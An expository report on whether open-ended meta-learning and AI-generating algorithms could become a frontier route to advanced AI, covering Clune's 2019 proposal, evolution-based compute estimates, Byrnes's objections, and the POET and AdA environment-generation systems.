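# Whether open-ended meta-learning will become a frontier route to advanced AI

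## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Open-ended meta-learning is a proposed route to advanced artificial intelligence in which an automated process produces learning systems, tests them, keeps the better ones and goes on finding new ones with no fixed end. It is inspired by biological evolution, which produced the human brain without a designer. Some researchers expect a process like this to matter for frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. Others doubt it. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "matter" covers several different forecasts and partly because the ordinary way of building models already contains something that looks like meta-learning.

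### How people build a frontier model now

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting these weights. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe as a sequence of phases, each of which may have its own dataset and loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the network is.

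The long phase is pretraining: training the network to predict a very large body of existing data, mostly text. Staff collect the text, strip out menus and duplicates, and weight the mixture toward sources they trust. The network then sees a stretch of it and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training pushes up

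$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is how many earlier tokens the network can see, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers, and so developers can use enormous amounts of it. For GPT-6 Astra, a model of September 2026, OpenAI puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining a large commercial model can take months.

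The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers finetune it on examples of the behavior they want, then adjust it toward the answers that people (or a stronger model in their place) prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward signal. For example, the model makes several attempts at a math problem, a checking program marks each one right or wrong, and the update makes whatever led to the right answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learned to reason at length before answering through this kind of training.

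Few developers publish their full training process. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) is an exception. It describes how Instella-MoE, an open model well short of the frontier, was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens and then went through supervised finetuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with some intermediate stages.

People choose the parts, and the *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report shows in how much detail. The Chinese lab DeepSeek uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks. Its engineers changed the function that scores how well a token matches an expert, and in the first several layers they replaced ordinary dense blocks with experts that a fixed rule picks from the token's ID number. They kept the prediction of several tokens at once unchanged because it had worked in the previous model. Developers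 choose data and rewards just as deliberately. OpenAI credits Astra's better behavior to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a proprietary mix of web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by training toward a written statement of the values the company wants the model to have.

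### Inner loop and outer loop

Some vocabulary makes it possible to say what an alternative would look like. A learner is a system that improves with experience: a network together with the rule, data and code that train it. (The network alone, once its weights stop changing, may or may not be a learner; that depends on whether it can still adapt some other way.)

The training code for a small network that reads handwritten digits includes a setting called the learning rate, which fixes how far each update moves the weights. If the rate is tiny, training is very slow, and if it is huge, the weights overshoot and never settle. An engineer who doesn't know the right value can write a script that trains ten copies of the network with different learning rates, scores each copy on images not used in training, and keeps the rate that did best.

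Each copy's training is an inner loop, in which one learner learns a task. The script that runs the ten copies is the outer loop, which changes the learner itself and evaluates each change by how well the inner loop then goes. The engineer can delete all ten sets of weights afterwards because she wanted only the learning rate, which is a fact about how to learn digits and contains no knowledge of any digit. Improving a learner through an outer loop is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

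Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write the arrangement as one optimization nested in another. Cut down to a single task, it is

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; L^{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L^{\text{train}}(\theta,\omega)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\omega$ is whatever the outer loop may change (the learning rate, in the example), $L^{\text{train}}$ is the error on the training images and $L^{\text{val}}$ is the error on the images held back. The right-hand formula is the inner loop and the left-hand one is the outer loop. The inner "arg min" means wherever training ends up, because the learning rate would make no difference if training always found the true minimum. The outer loop sets $\omega$, which stays fixed while the inner loop runs. With many tasks instead of one, the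 outer loop minimizes the total error across all of them, and the hope is that the $\omega$ it finds will also suit tasks outside the set. Hospedales and colleagues call failure to do so meta-overfitting, and report that it is fairly common when the outer loop has only a few tasks.

How much of this counts as meta-learning depends on the definition. Schaul and Schmidhuber's 2010 definition, which *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) repeats, covers any algorithm that uses experience to change a learning algorithm so that it learns better from further experience. The ten copies meet this definition. But Hospedales and colleagues point out that researchers rarely call plain trial and error over settings meta-learning, and they reserve the word for methods that optimize the inner algorithm end to end against an explicit outer objective. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020)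 gives MAML as a standard example of the narrower kind. MAML's outer loop uses calculus to compute which small change to the learner would make the inner loop more effective, so it doesn't need to train many competing learners and discard most of them. The broad sense is more useful here because some of the most interesting recent searches are closer to the ten copies than to MAML.

Two complications matter later. An inner loop need not touch the weights at all. Give a language model a few worked examples in its input and it will often pick up the pattern and continue it, with every weight as it was before. That is in-context learning, and on the usual reading the adaptation to the examples is the inner loop and the training that made it possible is the outer one. (van Duijn and colleagues attach the labels the other way round, with the pretrained model as the inner loop.)

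The textbook also suggests that in the ordinary training pipeline the phases are inner loops, and engineers' manual choices about how to run them act as an outer loop. On that view, DeepSeek's staff were acting as an outer loop when they carried over a feature because it had worked last time. The comparison is fair, but it would count every laboratory as doing meta-learning, which would leave nothing to forecast. This report therefore asks about explicit outer-loop search, in which an automated process generates variants of a learner, tests them and keeps some, doing work that people would otherwise do by judgment.

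### Meta-learning, open-endedness and self-improvement

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three ideas that can each occur alone. Meta-learning improves a learner. Open-endedness means having no fixed endpoint. Self-improvement means a system changes itself for the better.

The learning-rate script is only meta-learning. It stops after ten copies, and it works on the network without changing itself.

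Novelty search, a method by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, illustrates open-endedness without meta-learning. An ordinary evolutionary program breeds candidates toward a goal, such as a robot gait that covers ground quickly, and discards those that get no closer. Novelty search ignores the goal and favors candidates that behave unlike anything in its archive of earlier finds, so it never reaches a point where it has succeeded. The candidates can be gaits that never learn anything, and the search procedure itself stays fixed. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) credits the method with only some of the flavor of open-endedness, which it treats as a matter of degree, and reports that even searches aimed at variety eventually run out of new things to find. A stricter definition requires results to be both new to an observer and learnable by that observer, which excludes a generator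 of endless random noise.

A system can improve itself without getting better at learning or continuing to improve. For example, a program might time its own sorting routine, rewrite the routine to run faster, and halt, with no change in its ability to learn. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that keep updating their own memory, skills or weights from experience, and notes that such an agent can remain bounded by the fixed tasks and feedback that people gave it. The paper also points out that a system may be able to change its contents without being able to change how they change. An agent that edits its notes every night under a procedure its designers wrote has only the first ability. If it can also edit the procedure, it has much more freedom, though still no guarantee of finding anything new.

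A system that combines all of these would improve learners, including itself, without ever settling on a final result. This combination is what excites people, but evidence for one part of it is not evidence for the rest. For example, even a very successful search for learning rates would give us no evidence about whether any search can keep producing surprises for years.

### What the forecast could mean

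Stanley and colleagues wrote that open-endedness might be "a path to AI, or the path to AI". Those are two separate forecasts, and since 2017 a third has become possible, in which AI systems do the searching.

The replacement claim is that outer-loop search will produce general AI in place of hand-designed training. This is the boldest of the three claims, and it covers the computer scientist Jeff Clune's 2019 proposal for "AI-generating algorithms", which would search over network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. The component claim is that outer-loop search will supply important parts of frontier models, such as training rules, code or the simulated environments in which a model practices, while people still decide the overall design. The research claim is that AI agents searching over training methods will drive frontier progress. An agent here is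 a language model together with the code, prompts, tools and memory that let it act, which are called a scaffold or harness. It would work roughly as a human researcher does, by having an idea, editing the training code, running it and checking the results.

A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another, mainly because of how much compute search requires. Every step of an outer loop requires running at least part of an inner loop. Training ten copies of a digit reader takes very little compute, but training ten copies of a model that needs months of pretraining takes as much as training ten frontier models, and a serious search over whole learners would need far more than ten. Someone persuaded by this will expect search to work on things that take little compute to test, such as a piece of code or a rule tried out on small networks, with people then using the winners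 in the large training run. That person accepts the component claim but not the replacement claim. However, a rule that wins on small networks may not win on large ones, which is meta-overfitting again.

The same worry about cost can instead lead someone to the research claim. Human researchers do not try everything; they guess well and run few large experiments. If agents learn to guess well too, they could drive progress even while the recipe they improve remains pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Their work would not have to be open-ended, since they could spend all their time lowering one number. Conversely, someone could accept the component claim but doubt the research claim, arguing that narrow searches work because people picked the problem and wrote the test, and that picking problems is the hard part.

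Someone can even believe the replacement claim while caring little about the component claim. Stanley and colleagues suggest that evolution may be simpler to write down than the brain it produced. Someone who takes that seriously may expect a search over whole learners to succeed eventually, and regard tuning the parts of today's models as a distraction from it. That person needs to give a date, or at least an estimate of the computation needed, because a route that works only after another method has already produced general AI matters little to a forecast about the frontier.

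The research claim and the replacement claim would be hard to separate if agents made every design choice without supervision, because the training would no longer be "hand-designed" even if the recipe looked familiar. Short of that, the research claim is about who designs the training, and the replacement claim is about whether a search makes designing it unnecessary.

### What to ask of each case

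Proposals and systems in this area use very different vocabularies, but we can compare them by asking what the search varies, what selects among the variants, and whether the result reached a frontier model.

Hospedales and colleagues use a similar question about what varies to sort the field. They list things an outer loop can change, including a network's starting weights, the rule that updates them, the loss function, the architecture, the choice and order of training examples, and the simulator that produces the data. Anything a given system's outer loop doesn't change stays as people set it, and these fixed parts are often more informative than the parts that vary. For instance, a search that varies only the scaffold around a fixed language model inherits everything the model learned in pretraining.

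Selection depends on the evaluator, the test or score that determines which variants a search keeps. The evaluator may be accuracy on held-out data, a program's running time, a measure of novelty, or a person's opinion. A search can be no better than its evaluator, because it keeps whatever scores well, including variants that score well for a bad reason. The evaluator also limits which problems a search can take on, since the promise of a research direction is harder to measure than running time. It also matters who wrote the evaluator and whether the search can alter it.

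For the learning-rate script the answers are short: one number varies, accuracy on unseen images selects, and nothing reached a frontier model.

That last answer is seldom so clear. A discovery might be part of a released model, or it might only have sped up the computers that trained the model, which is still a contribution but of a different kind. Outsiders often cannot tell. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that companies seldom publish every element of their models and training because they want to keep a competitive edge, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* makes a similar point about most models whose weights are free to download. So "no" will sometimes mean only that no developer has reported it. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's training in a few short paragraphs, and a reader could not tell from them whether a person or a script picked the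 learning rate.

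## Clune's 2019 proposal for algorithms that generate AI

The fullest statement of the replacement claim is Jeff Clune's long essay *AI-GAs* (2019), written while he was at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming. Clune describes two main routes to general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. He thought nearly the whole field was on one of them without having said so, and he wanted more people to try the other.

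### The manual path and the alternative

Clune calls the usual route to AI the manual path, in which researchers find the building blocks of intelligence, mostly one paper at a time, and someone later combines them. His list of candidate blocks, which he calls very partial, has nearly sixty entries, including attention (a mechanism that lets a network weigh parts of its input by relevance), planning, causal reasoning and theory of mind.

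Clune worried more about assembling the building blocks than about finding them. Blocks can be combined in a huge number of ways, a version of one may work with some blocks but not others, and a machine made of dozens of interacting black boxes would be very hard to debug. The most ambitious combinations he could point to had around six to thirteen parts. He guessed that the full job might need something like the Apollo program, whereas the field works in small teams that publish often.

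An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would remove the need for people to assemble AI from building blocks. It is an outer loop that starts with very little and learns both the blocks and how they fit together. Clune says it needs three "pillars", each of which the algorithm must learn or produce itself instead of receiving from people.

One pillar is the architecture, the way a network's parts connect. Programs that search over architectures were already doing well in 2019.

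Clune also proposes having AI learn its own learning algorithm, and he describes two families of work. Methods like MAML keep an ordinary update rule and learn starting weights from which that rule makes fast progress. The other family trains a recurrent network on many tasks that each require learning. The network's weights stay frozen during each task, so it has to learn through changes in its running internal state. Clune likes this approach because evolution, also a slow outer process, produced brains that learn quickly within a lifetime. He also wanted to vary the components of the learner. To reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it picks up new ones, his group built networks in which some neurons can switch learning on or off elsewhere in the network. One such system learned 600 tasks in sequence.

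The remaining pillar is the environment, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied. An agent learns only the skills its environment rewards. Self-play, in which an agent practices against copies of itself, has produced superb Go players, but an agent trained only on Go will not learn to write poetry. The algorithm therefore also has to generate environments and present them in a useful order.

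For a modest goal, people can specify the goal and have the algorithm generate the training material that best serves it. Clune's group trained one network to make images for a second network to learn from. The second network learned to read handwritten digits four times faster than it did from real examples, though people would not recognize the images. Clune thought this approach would fail for general intelligence because any measure of progress would mislead the search. He preferred an open-ended process that keeps producing new challenges and agents that can solve them, and he expected one of those agents to eventually be a general AI. His group's first attempt was POET, which generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers.

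Clune writes that he does not know what should decide which environments to keep. His best suggestion is to keep an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do, and if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. The proposal lets almost everything vary but leaves this evaluator open, which is a big gap because the search can be no better than its evaluator. Clune also says that nobody had yet tried to combine the three pillars, so in 2019 there was no system to assess.

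An AI-GA need not be evolutionary or open-ended. Its outer loop could equally use gradient-based optimization, and Clune gives the example of an AI-GA that aims to pass the Turing test and halts when it does.

Many of the ideas in Clune's proposal were old. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote his 1987 diploma thesis on self-referential learning, in which a program also tries to improve how it learns, and his later PowerPlay system invents new problems for itself. Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell argued in 1990 that a network with fixed weights can still learn. Clune combined the ideas into one research program and argued that it might produce general AI sooner than other approaches.

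### What he forecast

In his abstract, Clune called the manual and AI-GA routes "roughly equally promising". Later in the essay, he said he thought the AI-GA route was more likely to produce general AI first, though he had "high uncertainty" and thought either could get there first. He gave no date or probability. He expected the manual route to produce stronger and more useful systems in the near to middle term. He wrote that his confidence in AI-GAs would rise greatly if vastly more compute appeared overnight, but that otherwise the manual route had the advantage of needing less compute.

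Clune's main reasons for proposing AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) were that learned systems tend to displace hand-designed ones, that evolution has already produced general intelligence once, and that an AI-GA can easily use whatever compute becomes available. He also thought the approach would need fewer building blocks than hand-designing AI, and that small teams could start on it immediately.

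### Do learned parts displace designed ones?

Clune's best example is computer vision. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand, with poor results. They then wrote detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the detectors as well and did better. Clune expected architectures and learning algorithms to go from hand-designed to learned in the same way. He cited an architecture search that had produced the best result at the time on ImageNet, a competitive image recognition benchmark.

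Clune's history is accurate, but it does not fully support his case for having machines design the learner too. In 2012, learning replaced people's knowledge about images, while people still designed the learner. Clune relies on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that simple methods able to use massive compute win in the long run. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that every success Sutton lists is a learning algorithm that a person wrote. One can consistently think that machines should learn everything about the world and that people should write the learner.

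The architecture searches are better evidence, since they did change the learner, but the ones that beat human designers started close to human designs. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) quotes Esteban Real, the Google researcher behind some of the best results, on this point. The searches rearranged layers that people already knew to be good, so "we could expect a good answer". Real's team then built AutoML-Zero, which started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in the direction that reduces error. That is impressive, but people had been using gradient descent for decades, and in 2021 AutoML-Zero's designs still did not rival human ones.

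Clune was right that AI-GAs can make use of more compute, but so can pretraining. He compared a search that scales to assembling AI from parts, which doesn't, and he gave little weight to the option of simply making a designed learner bigger.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune says learning as much as possible is the only approach that we are certain can work, because it worked on Earth. Natural selection, a simple algorithm, produced the human mind from the simplest replicators.

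This shows that it is possible. Whether it also shows that it is feasible is a separate question, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They distinguish two arguments that people tend to conflate. The first is that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, the problem can't be so hard, and clever engineers should be able to solve it. This supports the manual path as much as Clune's. The second is that we could get comparable results by running evolution-like algorithms on fast enough computers. Only the second argument favors an AI-GA over the manual path, and it needs an extra premise about computing power.

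Both arguments assume that intelligence was not very hard to evolve, and our own existence is poor evidence for that. Even if only one living planet in $10^{1000}$ ever produced intelligent life, whoever evolved there would look back and find that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If Earth was that lucky, rerunning its amount of search would almost certainly not produce intelligence.

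How much this matters depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, I should think it more likely that I live in a world with many observers. That favors worlds where intelligence evolves easily, so the worry mostly goes away, though for reasons that have almost nothing to do with biology. Those who reject the assumption have to look at the evolutionary record, such as its timing and the traits that evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom find that the record rules out many, but not all, of the particular ways intelligence could be exceedingly hard to evolve. They conclude that evolution should still raise our confidence in human-level AI. That is weaker than Clune's certainty, and the same doubt applies to any estimate of compute that treats Earth as a typical case.

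### The compute objection in numbers

Clune concedes that natural evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that forecasts advanced AI by treating compute as the main bottleneck. As one reference point, she estimated that animal nervous systems performed about $10^{41}$ operations from the first neurons to modern humans. Epoch AI has summarized her approach.

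Outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, come to about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Developers seldom publish such figures, so larger runs may well exist by now. Dividing one number by the other gives

$$\frac{10^{41}}{5 \times 10^{26}} = 2 \times 10^{14}$$

or two hundred trillion runs of that size. A run ten times larger would take only one zero off. If the largest run grew tenfold every two years, which is already generous, closing the gap would take almost thirty years. Cotra allowed for better algorithms by letting the requirement fall over time, but only to about $10^{36}$, which is still two billion Grok 4 runs.

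Shulman and Bostrom had arrived at even larger numbers. They started with $10^{25}$ neurons alive at a time: $10^{24}$ in insects, raised tenfold to cover other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second it simulates. Squeezing a billion years of this into one year of computing means running a billion times faster than life, so the machine needs $10^{25} \times 10^3 \times 10^9 = 10^{37}$ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. Depending on how detailed the neurons are, they give a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. (The bottom of the range looks about a thousand times too low, since the cheapest neurons they mention would give roughly $10^{34}$.)

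They respond to their own numbers by arguing that a designed search need not repeat the waste in natural evolution. Engineers have electricity and don't have to evolve a cell's energy supply. Much of evolution went into things like the arms race between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Evolution often selected against intelligence, because big brains need a lot of energy and mature slowly. It also got stuck at local optima that an engineer would have noticed and avoided.

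Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the reduction in compute could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. This range matters more than any single figure. If Cotra's estimate of $10^{41}$ FLOP fell by five orders of magnitude, the search would still be infeasible for a long time. A reduction of ten would bring it down to about twenty thousand Grok 4 training runs, which is much closer but still out of reach. With a reduction of twenty-five, a single modern AI chip could finish the search in about ten seconds. That last case can't be right for any method we have, since researchers have used far more compute than that on evolutionary search without getting general intelligence. But the calculation itself doesn't show where between these cases the truth lies. Clune predicted that understanding what environments did for evolution would reduce the compute by orders of magnitude, but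 he did not say how many.

Simulating a physically realistic world would also take compute, whereas evolution already had one. Shulman and Bostrom think simpler artificial worlds built to reward reasoning would probably work better than copies of nature. I find that plausible, but Clune's environment pillar depends on it, and he had no rule for choosing the worlds.

I think the compute objection is a strong argument against Clune's timing but a weak one against his idea. Evolution required the most compute of Cotra's anchors, and other routes look like they need much less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, much of her report has held up, but its headline forecast of the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A search that needed anywhere near as much compute as evolution would succeed only after other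 routes had already produced advanced AI.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes's main argument would still apply if compute were plentiful. He thinks people will design the learning algorithm because that is the sensible way to get one.

He argues against a picture of advanced AI with three features: an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm; the search does the real design work, so people looking at the result can't tell why it learns anything; and the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, with the outer one switched off. He expects advanced AI to have at most two of these features. He doesn't object to searches that tune a human-designed learner, and he expects them to play a part. He therefore disputes the replacement claim but more or less accepts the component claim.

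He argues partly from precedent. Engineers who wanted a flapping robot studied flapping and aerodynamics rather than breeding robots, and people had designed all the learning algorithms then in use.

Byrnes also argues that automated search is good at producing algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for people to design by hand. An image classifier, for example, runs thousands of times a second and relies on more details about how trucks look than anyone could write down. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to run and rests on a few general principles that a person can understand. If each trial of a new learner takes weeks or months, the outer loop gets very few results to work with. Byrnes estimates that it would receive dozens of bits of information, which is enough to choose some settings but far too little to invent a new kind of learning.

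His last argument is about speed. If a search over some generic network arrives at an algorithm that needs a memory, it has to build that memory out of matrix multiplications, while the chip's own memory goes unused. A programmer who understood the algorithm would use the chip's memory.

In a reply to Byrnes's essay, one commenter accused him of ignoring Clune's essay, AutoML-Zero and a 2021 paper by John Co-Reyes and colleagues. The evolutionary search in that paper had arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in which an agent learns from the difference between successive predictions. Byrnes checked, and by his count the search had chosen at most 104 bits, which would go into thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that temporal-difference learning was among the options. I think Byrnes had the better argument.

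Byrnes's argument is weaker on other points. Another reply was that a well-chosen architecture could run almost any algorithm with much less than ten times the ideal amount of compute, whereas Byrnes had suggested orders of magnitude more. Neither side had a measurement. Someone also pointed out that flapping robots are an odd precedent for machine learning, which already relies on enormous automated searches.

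The reply that looks strongest in hindsight concerns GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 learns in context, so the trained network is in some sense itself a learning algorithm, and an automated process produced it. Byrnes granted part of this in an update, but maintained that it was the wrong kind of learning for general AI, since the network could not keep expanding its knowledge without further training. He may be right, but the example weakens his argument about information, which assumed that each trial of a learner would last something like a lifetime. Each trial for GPT-3 is a stretch of text, and pretraining includes an enormous number of them.

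Later work on automated discovery supports both sides. The 2022 paper *Discovered Policy Optimisation* says that attempts to discover reinforcement learning algorithms with little built-in structure had "thus far not been successful". Its researchers searched for one function inside a framework that people had already worked out, then studied the result and wrote a new algorithm by hand, which supports Byrnes's view. But Google DeepMind has since used large-scale meta-learning to find DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule that matches or beats the best existing ones, so Byrnes's remark that no known learning algorithm came out of an automated search is out of date.

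### What became of the contrast

The dominant models after 2019 do not fit either of Clune's routes. Developers made one kind of network, the transformer, much bigger. It combines only a handful of blocks from his list, including attention, skip connections and normalization, rather than dozens. Developers did get Apollo-sized budgets, but spent them mostly on scale.

This partly supports Clune. Nobody had to build separate modules for planning or theory of mind. Whatever abilities of that kind today's models have came from training, which fits the trend he described. But people designed the network and its training rule, and most of its training data was human writing, so none of his three pillars produced those abilities.

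Clune wrote that the manual path might turn out to need only a few building blocks, but that if everything were learned from a few basic principles it would look more like an AI-GA, and "true unification would validate it". I don't think a big hand-designed transformer should count as an AI-GA, because then his forecast could hardly have failed. His essay also lists generating text, alongside recognizing images and playing Go, among the things that no amount of compute would suddenly make sentient, so he does not seem to have had text prediction in mind as the route. The near-term half of his forecast was right, since the manual path did pull ahead. Which path will reach general AI first is still an open question.

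Clune's position has changed. In 2021 he described to Heaven an algorithm that starts without much intelligence and bootstraps itself, potentially to AGI. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, a talk from after his work on learning from online videos, he still said that AI-GAs may be the fastest path, but listed unsupervised pretraining among their likely essential ingredients. In a March 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL, he called training on human data "a fantastic accelerant", as quoted in the collection *Lessons from Jeff Clune*.

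Starting from a pretrained model changes the 2019 essay's argument but doesn't completely reverse it, since the essay had suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet. It answers the compute objection well, because the search no longer has to rediscover what people already know. But evolution started without that knowledge, so it is no longer an existence proof for the proposed approach. And a route that depends on pretraining no longer aims to replace hand-designed training, at least for now.

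In May 2026 Clune announced that he had co-founded a company, Recursive, to build AI that experiments on improving itself in an endless process of discovery. He said that, as he had written in 2019, this "will likely be the fastest path". But in 2019 he had expressed high uncertainty, and he was writing about an algorithm that bootstraps itself from scratch. An AI that runs experiments on AI is much closer to the research claim.

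## POET and AdA: training agents on generated environments

Clune's group first tried generating environments with POET in 2019, and DeepMind went much further in 2023 with an agent called AdA. Both involve simulated bodies in simulated worlds, and no developer has reported using either in a frontier model. But they are concrete examples of an automated process deciding what a learner should practice next, and developers of language models now spend a great deal of money on that problem.

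### How POET works

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested POET on a simulated two-legged walker crossing a two-dimensional obstacle course. The walker has motors at its hips and knees, and range sensors that detect the ground ahead. A tiny neural network, with about 2,800 weights, turns the sensor readings into motor commands. The walker earns points for moving forward, receives small penalties for tilting and for straining its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

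A few numbers describe each terrain: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the stairs, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat terrain paired with a walker that has random weights, then repeatedly adds terrains, trains walkers and moves walkers between terrains.

POET creates new terrains by copying ones whose walkers already score at least 200 and slightly changing some of the numbers that define them. It makes up to 512 candidates at a time and tries a current walker on each. POET discards a terrain as too hard for now if the walker scores below 50, and as too easy if the walker scores above 300. Among the rest, it gives priority to terrains unlike those it has already produced. It keeps at most 20 terrains, dropping the oldest to make room for new ones.

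Each walker trains only on its own terrain. The researchers used evolution strategies, which needs nothing but a score:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the walker's weights, $\epsilon_i$ is a random change to them, $\sigma$ sets the size of those changes, $E$ is the score on the course, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each update. POET tests $n = 512$ slightly changed copies of the walker and moves the weights in the direction of the changes that scored well.

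At intervals, POET also tests every walker on every other walker's terrain. If a walker outperforms the one currently training on a terrain, a copy of it replaces that walker and continues training there.

POET's outer loop varies the terrain, which is the walker's training data. It selects terrains that differ from earlier ones and on which the walker's score falls within a set range. Its designers fixed the walker's body, network, reward and training rule.

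### Why the detours mattered

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had generated and solved, and used the same training method to train walkers directly on each one from random weights. They made five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The walkers had learned to go as far as the first serious obstacle and stop, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

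That might only mean that the courses were too hard to learn from scratch, so the researchers also tried a conventional curriculum. The walker began on flat ground, and the obstacles grew toward the target course each time it scored 200. It had as much computation as POET had used on the sequence of terrains leading to that target. The curriculum often worked on the mildest of three difficulty levels but fell well short on the two harder ones.

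One episode shows what the curriculum lacked. A POET walker got better at crossing flat ground by training on stumps, which a person designing a course for flat ground would be unlikely to include. The walker had first learned to shuffle along flat ground in a crouch, which was slow but worked. At iteration 400, POET created a version of that terrain with small stumps and began training a copy of the walker there. The copy kept tripping, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and eventually scored 349. When the researchers separately trained the original crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations, it got no further than 309.

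The researchers then ran POET with transfer switched off. It still produced terrains and trained walkers on them, but it solved no courses at the hardest level. With transfer on, about half of the roughly 19,000 checks in each run ended with a walker from another terrain replacing the current one.

The experiment that switched off transfer is better evidence than the direct-training comparison. For that comparison, the researchers picked targets from courses POET had already solved, so POET could not lose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The transfer experiment avoids this hindsight because both versions started from the same place and could develop in any direction.

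POET's walkers learn good gaits for particular courses, but they do not learn to learn. A run also produces a set of increasingly hard courses. Wang and colleagues suggested that such a set could be used for meta-learning, which normally needs a person to choose the training tasks.

### AdA: choosing among billions of tasks

Other researchers were meanwhile working on a more general version of the same problem, called unsupervised environment design. The aim is to train a broadly capable agent without knowing which tasks it will eventually face. A common way to pick tasks is by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task $m$ and the score of the current agent $\pi$:

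$$\text{regret}(m) = V^{*}(m) - V^{\pi}(m)$$

Regret is zero on a task the agent has mastered and on an impossible task, where even the best possible agent scores nothing. Picking tasks with high regret therefore filters out both, as the upper and lower limits of POET's score window do. Nobody knows $V^*$ for a newly generated task, so any method has to estimate it. PAIRED, from 2020, trains a second network by reinforcement learning to build challenging tasks. Prioritized level replay instead samples tasks at random and keeps returning to those with the highest estimated regret.

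DeepMind used the replay method to train AdA (Adaptive Agent), which Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA acts in XLand, a 3D world that DeepMind introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). An XLand task combines a game, a physical layout and sometimes other players. For AdA, DeepMind added rules about what objects do. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some of these rules may be hidden from the agent, so it has to experiment.

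AdA sees the world through a first-person camera. Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and in training AdA gets up to six consecutive trials at the same task. The world resets between trials, but AdA keeps its memory, a transformer that can use recent observations, actions and rewards.

AdA does the kind of meta-learning Clune liked, in which the weights stay frozen during each task. If AdA discovers that two objects destroy each other, it stores that discovery only in its memory. Training rewards weights that make good use of such discoveries. The result is in-context learning in a 3D game instead of text.

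XLand allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The team built a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games. Most random tasks are far too hard or too easy, so an automated procedure chose among them. It trained AdA on an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and regularly tested new tasks from the pool. A new task replaced the lowest-regret task in the archive if its own regret was higher. Agents trained this way did far better than agents trained on randomly picked tasks. Over time, the tasks in the archive also became more complex, for instance with more hidden rules, although the procedure did not explicitly select for complexity.

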